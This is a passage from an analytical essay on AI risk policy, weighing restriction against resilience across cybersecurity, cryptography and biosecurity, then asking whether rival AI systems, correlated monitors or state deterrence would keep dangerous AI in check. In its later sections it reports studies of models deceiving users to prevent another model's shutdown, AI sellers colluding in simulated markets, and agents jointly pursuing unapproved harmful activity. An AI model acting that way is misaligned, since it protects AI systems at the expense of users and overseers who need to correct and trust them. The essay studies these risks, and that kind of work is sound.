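If defenders may not be ready in time, governments can try to keep dangerous AI away from attackers or make society better at withstanding attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan argue mainly for the second. Their 2026 essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. By their account, Thompson thinks that AI's capabilities can surprise even its developers and that this justifies extraordinary rules against selling products that are too dangerous.

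Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it targets harms that haven't happened yet, restricts companies that aren't the attackers, and bypasses the normal democratic process. They think extraordinary measures need a strong justification, though they don't rule them out. They have two main objections to relying on such measures.

Restricting a dangerous technology depends on controlling a single chokepoint. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and they had some success because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent. Its basic techniques are well known, and rival states can match the leaders within months. A breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat the policy at once, and the damage would be greater if society had built no other defences.

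The other objection is that restriction has to become harsher to keep working. If it gives only a few months' delay, a government that wants a longer one has to control open-weight models, then ordinary access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. The next dangerous technology would bring the same demands. The essay cites encryption software, whose export the US government once restricted, opening a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later governments undid those rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

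Resilience, by contrast, spreads defences across society. After the first internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested software automatically and improved how they delivered fixes, while access to computers stayed unrestricted. The essay admits that this took time, and that for a while fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. For AI, it proposes expert testing of schools, hospitals and power grids as well as technology companies. It also proposes better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help against biological attacks whether or not the attacker used AI.

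Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments neglect resilience. It needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the US government has become bad at such work. Restricting a few AI companies takes only a decision by the president, and it feels fair because it puts the burden on the firms that create the risk. The two had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing.

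This explanation makes the essay's case less reassuring. It gives good reasons for governments to build resilience, but also good reasons to expect that they won't build enough soon. Someone who uses the essay to argue that defenders will win has to explain why governments are about to do more.

Supporters of restriction also reply that defenders are slower than attackers. Papadatos, who thinks companies shouldn't release dangerous capabilities openly, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, answers that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used an open-weight model to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Both can be right, because a specialist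 AI company can adopt a new defence within days, while a hospital may have to wait for its suppliers.

Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. A company that finds a dangerous use of its closed model can block it, ban the user or withdraw the model. As AISI notes, nobody can do that once copies of an open-weight model are in circulation. A restriction that turns out to be unnecessary can be lifted later, though some research and business will have been lost. If the capability could help someone start a pandemic, that difference is a strong argument for caution.

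The two policies conflict less than the argument suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that government tests before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that limits on access may help in the short run. Screening DNA orders also restricts access, but to a physical material instead of a model. Bostrom likewise suggests leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. A few months' delay helps a lot if defenders can use it to fix software, but much less if they need years to replace old equipment or build vaccine factories. In that case, either the restriction has to last longer or the work has to start before the capability exists.

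Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* that people should start early and speed up technologies that favour defence, an approach he called d/acc. His examples include air filtration, early detection of disease outbreaks, and software with a mathematical proof of its security. He prefers such technologies partly because they don't require everyone to trust one powerful government or company.

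The 100-flaw model supports the idea, but the benefit depends heavily on the choice of technology. Starting from p = 0.1 on both sides, a tool that raises only the defenders' chance to 0.5 cuts the usable flaws from nine to five, while one that raises both sides' chances to 0.5 increases them to 25. A program that finds flaws can do either, depending on who gets it and when, whereas an air filter is no use to an attacker. But somebody has to pay for the filters and install them before the outbreak. Buterin didn't rely on defence alone, and in 2025 he suggested that, if legal liability proved too weak, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, to give people more time to prepare.

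## Attack and defence in cybersecurity and biology

Cybersecurity is probably the best case for the claim that well-meaning people with AI can outpace malicious ones, because a developer can sometimes fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of computers within days. Biology is a harder test of the claim because there is no equivalent way to update people's immune systems.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

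DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge to test whether AI systems could find and repair software flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% a year earlier. DARPA first reported 77% and 61% because it had miscounted the planted flaws. The average patch took 45 minutes, and each task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

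These percentages combine the work of seven systems, so a defender with only one of them would probably have done worse. Software maintainers might also reject a patch that passes a contest's tests, as METR found with other AI-written code. But by March 2026 the finalists had also found 83 flaws in important software outside the contest, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The next large test, with much stronger AI, began in April 2026, when Anthropic started Project Glasswing. The project gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic thought too dangerous to release without better safeguards. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update from May, reports that these organisations found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an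 earlier version with an earlier model.

Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws. Most of the flaws it found were still unfixed on 22 May.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated the flaw as serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| They confirmed that it was real and serious | 1,094 |
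| Anthropic had reported it as serious to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had patched it | 75 |

Anthropic sent about 175 of the 530 reports before they had been checked, to maintainers who had asked for this. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic fairly points out that many of its reports were recent. It also says companies that used one of its public models on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

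Nearly five months into the project, most of the backlog remained. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 26,153 findings, about a tenth of which had reached a maintainer. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421, or 1.6% of the findings.

Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but he also found a reason to think the backlog is less dangerous than it looks. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that Anthropic hasn't released enough detail for outsiders to check its claims. The number of dangerous flaws is therefore uncertain, but Anthropic and its critics agree that people can't check and fix them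 as fast as AI finds them. Anthropic has since said it will shift its help from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the fixes installed. It has also extended the project to about 150 more organisations, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

An unfixed flaw becomes much more dangerous once attackers can find it too. Kimi K3.1 Pro brought strong hacking skills to open-weight models in November, seven months after Glasswing began. Mozilla had used its head start to repair Firefox, but many volunteer projects hadn't had time to make their own repairs.

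### Proofs that rule out flaws

Defenders can avoid some of this work by proving that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. A mathematical proof covers every input within its assumptions, not just the inputs that somebody tested. Such proofs used to take a great deal of labour. One for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). In some cases, Claude first had to patch flaws that made the property false.

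Attackers can also use a better search tool. But a proof rules out a whole class of flaws, including those neither side has found, so attackers gain nothing from searching harder for them.

A proof about code rules out only the flaws it covers, and only when its assumptions hold. One proof shows that test programs built from a library for a certain kind of chip can't crash with a memory error, but it assumes that the programs do one thing at a time and that their input stays below a set size. No proof about code can stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller, and a proven library doesn't help a hospital until the hospital's software supplier uses it.

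### Organisations that fall behind

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that the debate about AI and hacking focuses too much on companies like Google, which can afford the best defences. They describe most organisations as "trailing-edge", meaning that they run old software, employ few security staff and install fixes late. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

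This neglect may have made financial sense, because there were always more vulnerable organisations than skilled criminals to attack them. Suppose an attack on a small clinic costs $10,000 in skilled work and brings in $3,000 on average. A criminal who wants money will leave the clinic alone. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the same attack makes a $2,000 profit, even though the clinic's defences are no weaker. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to help attackers exploit flaws sooner, so even a clinic that caught up with today's best defenders might be too slow.

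The known attacks fit this argument, though good data are scarce. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and demand money from them. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Bengio and colleagues found growing evidence of such attacks, much of it from AI companies' own security analyses. Those analyses will miss attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers.

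The main reason for optimism is that small organisations don't have to defend themselves alone. A clinic that uses Apple's phones and Google's servers benefits from those companies' security teams. Murphy and Stone accept this but point out that many organisations also depend on software and equipment of their own, which no large technology company maintains.

Health care organisations take 491 days on average to patch software, an official at the US government's health research agency said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to catch up with leading models at hacking. If both figures hold, a typical hospital will install a fix nine to twelve months after attackers can get a model that finds the flaw. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than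 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell security products, but hospitals' patching times suggest the warning is justified.

Defenders in cybersecurity can often lose without a catastrophe, as they do now. An attack on a hospital can kill patients, but attackers would probably have to stop power, water or medical care across whole countries for a long time to kill millions of people. Engineers can restore many systems from backups or run them by hand.

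### The weaknesses in cryptography

Much of the internet relies on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers exchange secrets without first agreeing on a password. It also lets a computer check who signed a message. Its security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography now in use (Anthropic, 2026). They told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to publish and when. They haven't named the affected algorithms, published their methods or given the exact dates of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

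Both companies say that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. But the fault is in the mathematics, not in a particular program, so defenders have to replace the algorithms rather than issue an ordinary patch. They can use the post-quantum standards that NIST, the US standards agency, published in August 2024, which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. On 2 December US agencies urged organisations to adopt these standards faster, and eight technology companies backed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

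Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Google can speed up the change for many others. Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*, reports that from 15 March 2027 Google's Chrome browser will stop accepting one older type of key from the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. Google didn't say why. Most of the affected websites will probably switch in time, because few would be willing to have all Chrome users see a warning page.

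Other organisations will take much longer. Earlier changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years (Pogorelec, 2026, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*). An executive order in 2026 brought the US government's deadline forward from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), but in October government auditors found that agencies were failing to prepare (Geller, 2026, *US government lagging in transition to post-quantum encryption, GAO finds*). The National Security Agency (NSA) warned that some equipment organisations buy today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

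This shows how defenders can use lead time. The developers found the danger before any known attacker, told people who could act on it and kept the details secret. But two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests others could too. If a hostile state needs two years to do so, Anthropic and OpenAI will probably be ready, but many government agencies won't.

Replacing the algorithms also can't protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted communications now in the hope of reading them later, which the new weaknesses might make possible.

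The replacement may also have weaknesses. On 30 November Anthropic published a separate attack on mathematics related to two of the new standards. The attack would almost certainly need a quantum computer, and NIST remains confident in both standards. But a NIST official told Johnson that every round of the agency's evaluations had eliminated at least one algorithm because of newly discovered flaws. The NSA now stresses that organisations should build systems that let them easily replace one algorithm with another, so that the next discovery is less disruptive.

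### Trials of AI help in the laboratory

In biology, written tests suggest that AI could help an attacker a lot. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested whether people without training could use such knowledge in computer-based tasks. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and their odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

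Laboratory work also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI can provide that skill. Earlier hands-on trials had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks. This one had 153 participants with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

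The researchers randomly chose 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and switched off some of the models' safeguards. The other 76 could use only the internet. Nobody received instructions for the experiments or help from a person. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Success with AI relative to internet only |
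|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 times (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 times (p = 0.059) |
| Typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 times (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The trial found no benefit from AI on the main measure, but only nine people succeeded, so the interval is wide. It runs from a large reduction in success to an increase of more than two and a half times. A trial of this size would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate from about 6.6% to 13%.

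The estimate of 1.42 uses more of the data, but Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. People with AI also got further on average. A larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Overall, AI from mid-2025 probably gave novices some help with laboratory work, but far less than its scores on written tests suggest.

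The participants' experience helps explain the gap. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a hand movement by watching someone do it. The models also often gave wrong details about the materials needed for one task, and a novice couldn't tell that they were wrong.

The models in this trial are now more than a year old, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, an essay by one of the people behind the trial, recommends repeating such studies every six months. It also calls for studies of experts, who can recognise bad advice and already have the practical skills. In Anthropic's test for Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 for plans written with AI and 0.37 for plans written with only the internet. Even their best plans were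 not fully workable. The test measured only planning, so nobody yet knows how much AI helps an expert in the laboratory.

### Obstacles outside the model

In some respects, the trial makes an attack look easier than it is. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a list of available materials and no need to hide what they were doing. Most attackers would lack these advantages and would have to obtain equipment and materials without attracting attention. Producing a pathogen is also only part of an attack.

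In other respects, the trial may make an attack look harder than it would be. A real group might have years instead of eight weeks, and could work as a team and recruit someone with training. According to GovAI's essay, nobody knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect in the real world.

A hacker needs little more than a computer, so better AI removes much of what used to limit attacks. Someone planning a biological attack still needs physical supplies, even with perfect advice. Governments can monitor or restrict some of those supplies, so defenders have a chance to stop an attack before it begins.

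### Screening, detection and vaccines

One such supply is synthetic DNA. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that has promoted this screening since 2009, have estimated that they hold about 80% of the world's capacity. In 2025 most countries still let suppliers decide whether to screen.

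Screening 80% of capacity stops fewer than 80% of attackers, because a determined one can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Closing the last gaps therefore adds the most protection. But incomplete screening can still catch careless attackers and give the police a warning.

The screening software can improve quickly. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI could alter the designs of dangerous proteins so that screening tools failed to recognise them. Before publishing, the team worked with the tools' makers on an update that caught about 97% of the altered designs most likely to work. The researchers also restricted access to the most sensitive details. Like Anthropic and OpenAI with the cryptography findings, they found a weakness first and gave defenders time to respond. But the update protects only against orders placed with suppliers that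 use it.

If prevention fails, the response must be fast. An outbreak that doubles every week grows about 20,000-fold in 100 days. If it is detected two weeks earlier, only a quarter as many people have caught the disease when the response begins. Routine tests look mainly for known diseases, so an unfamiliar pathogen could spread unnoticed until enough people fell ill. Sequencing all the genetic material in sewage samples could reveal it sooner, but only where somebody collects and analyses the samples.

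Vaccines are slower still. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first vaccine to pass a large trial almost eleven months later, a record time. By the end of 2021, about half the world's population had received a full course, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received even one dose. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021.

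AI can help design vaccines, but design was a small part of the time it took to develop the Covid-19 vaccines. The American company Moderna settled on its design within days of the virus's genome being published, then spent most of the following year on testing and production. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. To reach it, researchers and manufacturers would have to do much of the work before they knew which disease they were fighting. Air filters and good masks avoid this problem because they can work against many airborne diseases, including unknown ones.

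### Which side AI favours

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues left open whether AI would help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity. They also found it hard to judge how much the need for materials and equipment still limits attackers in biology. More than 100 experts contributed to their assessment, but it predates Glasswing, the cryptography findings and the results of the large laboratory trial. Its uncertainty came from a lack of data and is not evidence that the two sides are evenly matched.

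The newer evidence is mixed on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and it shows that the speed of defence varies widely, even within cybersecurity. By comparison, open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by three to ten months.

| Defence | Time |
|---|---|
| AI writes a patch in DARPA's contest | 45 minutes on average |
| Maintainers patch a serious flaw from Mythos Preview | Two weeks on average |
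| Anthropic and OpenAI replace their own cryptography | By mid-2027, about seven months after their announcement |
| Scientists develop a Covid-19 vaccine and Britain authorises it | Almost 11 months |
| A health care organisation patches its software | 491 days on average |
| Organisations everywhere replace their cryptography | 10 to 20 years in the past |

Mozilla could act quickly because it controlled its own code, could test a repair on a computer without endangering anyone, and could send it to users automatically. A hospital has to wait for suppliers and avoid interrupting care, so it is more like a country waiting for a vaccine. An update to DNA-screening software is more like a browser fix, even though it protects against a biological attack.

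The cryptography case also depended on preparation. Researchers had spent almost a decade choosing replacement algorithms because they were worried about quantum computers, and their work was ready when AI found a different problem. Air filters, vaccine factories and reserves of protective equipment could provide similar preparation in biology, but governments would have to pay for them before anyone knew what the threat was. Being late also does more harm in biology, because deaths that occur before a vaccine is ready can't be reversed, whereas a company can usually restore its data from a backup after an attack.

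## Whether rival AI systems would keep one another in check

Hospitals and governments are slow defenders, so some people hope that AI systems will do much of the defending themselves. The best-known advocate of this view is the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* records how he put it in March 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. His argument has roughly these steps:

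1. AI will improve gradually, through the work of many groups, so no system will suddenly appear far ahead of the rest.
2. Ideas spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead.
3. Some groups will build systems that are safe and obey people.
4. So anyone who faces a harmful AI will have a defensive AI that is at least as smart.
5. Countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs.
6. So the defensive systems will keep the harmful ones in check.

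LeCun argues that good AI systems would keep bad ones in check, which he calls "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". By the time a foreign government could use AI to persuade millions of Americans to vote for its favourite candidate, he expects people to deal with the digital world through personal AI assistants, which would discard the propaganda like spam. As evidence that ideas spread fast, he says that other groups reproduced AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, within three months and without detailed instructions. Koçak, Puranam and Truong reconstruct his premises in much the same way in *Why They Disagree* (2026).

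LeCun doesn't think today's AI could police other AI systems. He agreed in the interview that large language models are not controllable, and he hopes instead for a different design that would produce answers by pursuing an objective within built-in limits, such as obeying people. The leading systems are still language models, so if he is right, people will have to rely on uncontrollable systems to police other AI until someone builds his alternative.

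The history of countermeasures is also less reassuring than it sounds, because many arrived only after a lot of damage. That delay is tolerable with spam but not with a pandemic. The history also can't include any technology that destroyed the civilisation that would have recorded it. When Fridman raised nuclear weapons, LeCun answered that AI would advance continuously and spread quickly, with no equivalent of the Manhattan Project. That is a reason to doubt that one country will get a dangerous AI long before the others, but it doesn't show that a defence will exist.

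### Whether one system could pull far ahead

Recent events mostly support LeCun on this point. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of the same famous conjecture on the same day, and each independently found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only three to ten months.

But the advantage a lead gives depends on how fast AI is improving, as well as on the length of the lead. If the efficiency of AI software doubles every D months, a developer L months ahead of a rival has software 2^(L/D) times as efficient.

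| Time for efficiency to double | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 13 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 2 months | 8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

If efficiency doubles every 13 months, as Patel and Han's measurements imply, a six-month lead hardly matters. An intelligence explosion would make the doubling time much shorter, and Bengio thinks one could take a single company from human-level AI to something far beyond it within months. If efficiency doubled every month, rivals who needed three months to copy an idea, the time LeCun mentions, would be one-eighth as efficient as the leader.

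Nobody knows how large an advantage would be decisive in a conflict. A rival that copies an idea still needs the chips to use it. Bengio expects the rising cost of training to leave very few organisations able to build the most advanced systems, even if the ideas spread widely.

### Whether different systems make different mistakes

Rival systems protect people better if one catches what another misses. Suppose five AI monitors each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss one attack in 100,000. If half of each monitor's misses come from a weakness that all five share, they all miss about one attack in 20.

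Models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models answering harder questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those with different designs from different companies.

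Some of this agreement arises simply because certain wrong answers are tempting to almost everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. It also measured how similarly 38 models write by checking whether two models' responses could be compressed better together than apart. Pairs that wrote less alike shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the average correlation was modest (−0.22).

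Tieman and Markou then chose sets of five models that differed as much as possible by this measure. Under majority vote, these sets gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable sets. A defender can therefore gain some independence by choosing models carefully, but the result falls far short of five independent chances to catch an attack. Both studies used exam-style questions, so their numbers may not apply to catching a rogue AI.

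According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun complained at the VivaTech conference that AI companies poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, which has produced a monoculture. This weakens his argument. Engineers who move between companies keep any one company from getting far ahead, but they also spread the same methods and probably the same weaknesses.

### Whether they would oppose one another

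The balance also fails if the systems cooperate at people's expense. Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets, where sellers can all earn more from customers by keeping prices high. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four AI sellers in a market for 200 rounds, told each to maximise its long-run profit, and gave them no way to communicate. When Anthropic's Claude ran all four sellers, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made. Google's Gemini captured 72%, DeepSeek 24%, and OpenAI's GPT none, because its prices drifted too high and never settled. Among markets that mixed makers, only those with one model from each maker were significantly less collusive than the average single-maker market. Lee used each maker's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models may behave differently.

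Other experiments are more favourable to LeCun's view. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied how the sellers differed.

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two alike, both patient | 22% |
| One patient, one interested only in quick profit | 10% |
| One with less data about past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
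| Three alike | 36% |
| Five alike | 3% |

Differences in aims and information weakened cooperation, but a difference in size did not. Cooperation eventually broke down as the number of sellers grew, though three sellers did better together than two. A world with many AI systems that serve different owners may therefore be safer than one with two or three.

High prices don't prove that the sellers are colluding, either. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that members of a real cartel punish a seller who undercuts them, whereas AI agents may charge too much because they have misread the market. One of Lee's results fits the second explanation. In his mixed markets, the Gemini sellers that kept prices high responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. Cooperation that nobody enforces might collapse as soon as one system could gain by breaking it.

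A different kind of experiment gives more direct reason to doubt that AI systems would police one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports tests of eight leading models of the time. The researchers told each model about its past dealings with another model, but never asked it to protect that model. All eight sometimes acted to prevent the other model's shutdown, including by deceiving their users. They did so even for a model they recognised as uncooperative, and more often for a cooperative one, at rates of up to 99%.

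The researchers' possible explanations are a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Whatever the reason, an AI that won't report another AI is a poor guard. But a general aversion to harm would presumably protect people too, so the behaviour doesn't show that AI systems would join forces against humans.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mixed. Tieman and Markou mention a 2026 attack on Hugging Face in which hundreds of AI agents worked together on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few of them refused. But the company's defenders also used AI, as LeCun would have predicted.

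Defenders of the balance can also point out that conspiracies are hard to carry out. Many military coups fail because the plotters can't trust one another, and a plotter willing to betray the government may betray his partners too. AI systems would also have to hide the plot from their owners. Copies of one model might find conspiring easier, because each could predict what the others would do.

### A balance that leaves people out

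Even if rival systems did restrain one another, people might not be safe. Two powers are in balance when neither can defeat the other, and they can remain so whatever they do to a third party. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria each feared that the others would gain too much from a weak Poland. They kept the balance by dividing the country among themselves, and by 1795 it no longer existed as a state. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union avoided fighting each other directly, while wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions of people.

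If misaligned AI systems held one another in check, people would be in the position Poland was in when its neighbors divided it up. The systems might agree to share out land and electricity, because they would lose less that way than by fighting. People would be safe only if at least one of the systems cared about them, or if the systems would lose something by harming them.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne class a "multipolar" outcome, in which rival AI systems keep one another in check, as a form of oversight. They doubt it would last, because new capabilities would keep upsetting the balance and people would have to survive every period of danger. If an upset came every 20 years and carried a 2% chance of disaster, the total risk would be about 4% over 40 years and 64% over 1,000 years.

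The best defence of the multipolar outcome is that a balance wouldn't have to last a thousand years, because 40 would give people time to develop better methods of control. If one system began to become stronger than the others, they would have a reason to unite against it. A weak party can also benefit from rivalry between strong ones. Siam, now Thailand, lost territory to Britain and France but kept its independence, partly because both empires wanted a buffer between their colonies. People might survive among rival AI systems similarly, particularly if they still owned property and ran institutions that the systems needed. But Siam had an army and a government that could bargain, so this defence works only while people keep some power of their own.

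### Deterrence between states

States, rather than AI systems, could also keep one another in check. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence. If one state built superintelligence first, it might use it to dominate the others, or it might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Both prospects give rivals a reason to stop the project early. They could spy on it, then sabotage it or attack its computers, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. A government that expects this has less to gain from racing for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the leading AI powers' situation.

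MAIM requires a government to act before a rival's project succeeds, when it can see only part of that project, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see. MAIM therefore depends on rivals being able to track each other's progress and disrupt it in time. If a government noticed 80% of attempts to gain dominance and stopped 80% of those it noticed, 36% would still succeed. Those odds might tempt a state that expected to rule the world if it succeeded.

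Critics doubt both assumptions. Satellites can photograph data centres, but they can't detect better algorithms. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster around February 2026, but the public didn't see the figures until November. Foreign spies may have known earlier. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argued in 2025 that the proposal's main warning sign, AI that rapidly improves itself, is too vague and may come too late. Developers can also spread their work over many sites and keep copies of their models, so sabotage might cause only a short delay. A government that expected to lose its chance to sabotage a rival's project would have a reason to attack immediately, which could start a war between nuclear powers.

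Supporters can answer that a threat can deter without being certain, and that the largest training runs still need enormous sites that are hard to hide. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also suggest making the stand-off more stable by agreeing on how each side would escalate, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. But MAIM does little about terrorists, and the three propose separate measures to keep dangerous AI and chips away from them.

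### How rivalry can make each system less safe

Competition that restrains AI developers can also lead them to neglect safety. Suppose two developers, A and B, are competing for a prize worth 100. Each can be careful or rush. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, but if only one rushes, it has a 90% chance. Each developer that rushes raises the chance of a disaster by ten percentage points, and in a disaster each developer would lose 200. The table gives A's expected result first and B's second.

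| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 50, 50 | −10, 70 |
| A rushes | 70, −10 | 10, 10 |

A does better by rushing whatever B does, getting 70 instead of 50 if B is careful and 10 instead of −10 if B rushes. The same is true for B, so both rush and get 10 each, when they could have had 50 each by being careful. This can happen even if neither is malicious or wrong about the danger. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call AI development a race in this sense, one that no single player can stop. Similar pressure leads companies to hand decisions over to AI.

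The result depends on how much a developer would lose in a disaster and how much it thinks rushing adds to the risk. In the table, rushing raises a developer's expected prize by 40 and the risk of disaster by ten percentage points, so if each developer would lose more than 400 in a disaster, both do better by being careful, whatever the other does. An AI catastrophe might kill the developers too, which gives them a strong reason to be careful, but only if they believe in the danger. A developer that would lose 1,000 would be careful if it thought rushing added ten percentage points to the risk, but would rush if it thought the figure was two. Bengio thinks developers easily convince themselves that they will solve the safety problem in time. He also worries that governments will take a rival's victory more seriously than a loss of control, because they have centuries of experience with war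 and none with rogue AI. The table also leaves out everyone else's losses, so a risk that a developer finds acceptable may still be far too high for the public.

An agreement could change the outcome if each side could check that the other was keeping to it. Bengio notes that this is hard with software, which is easy to modify and hide. He suggests making advanced chips that run only approved code. This might be feasible because few companies can make such chips, but he accepts that the plan could fail if training became far cheaper.

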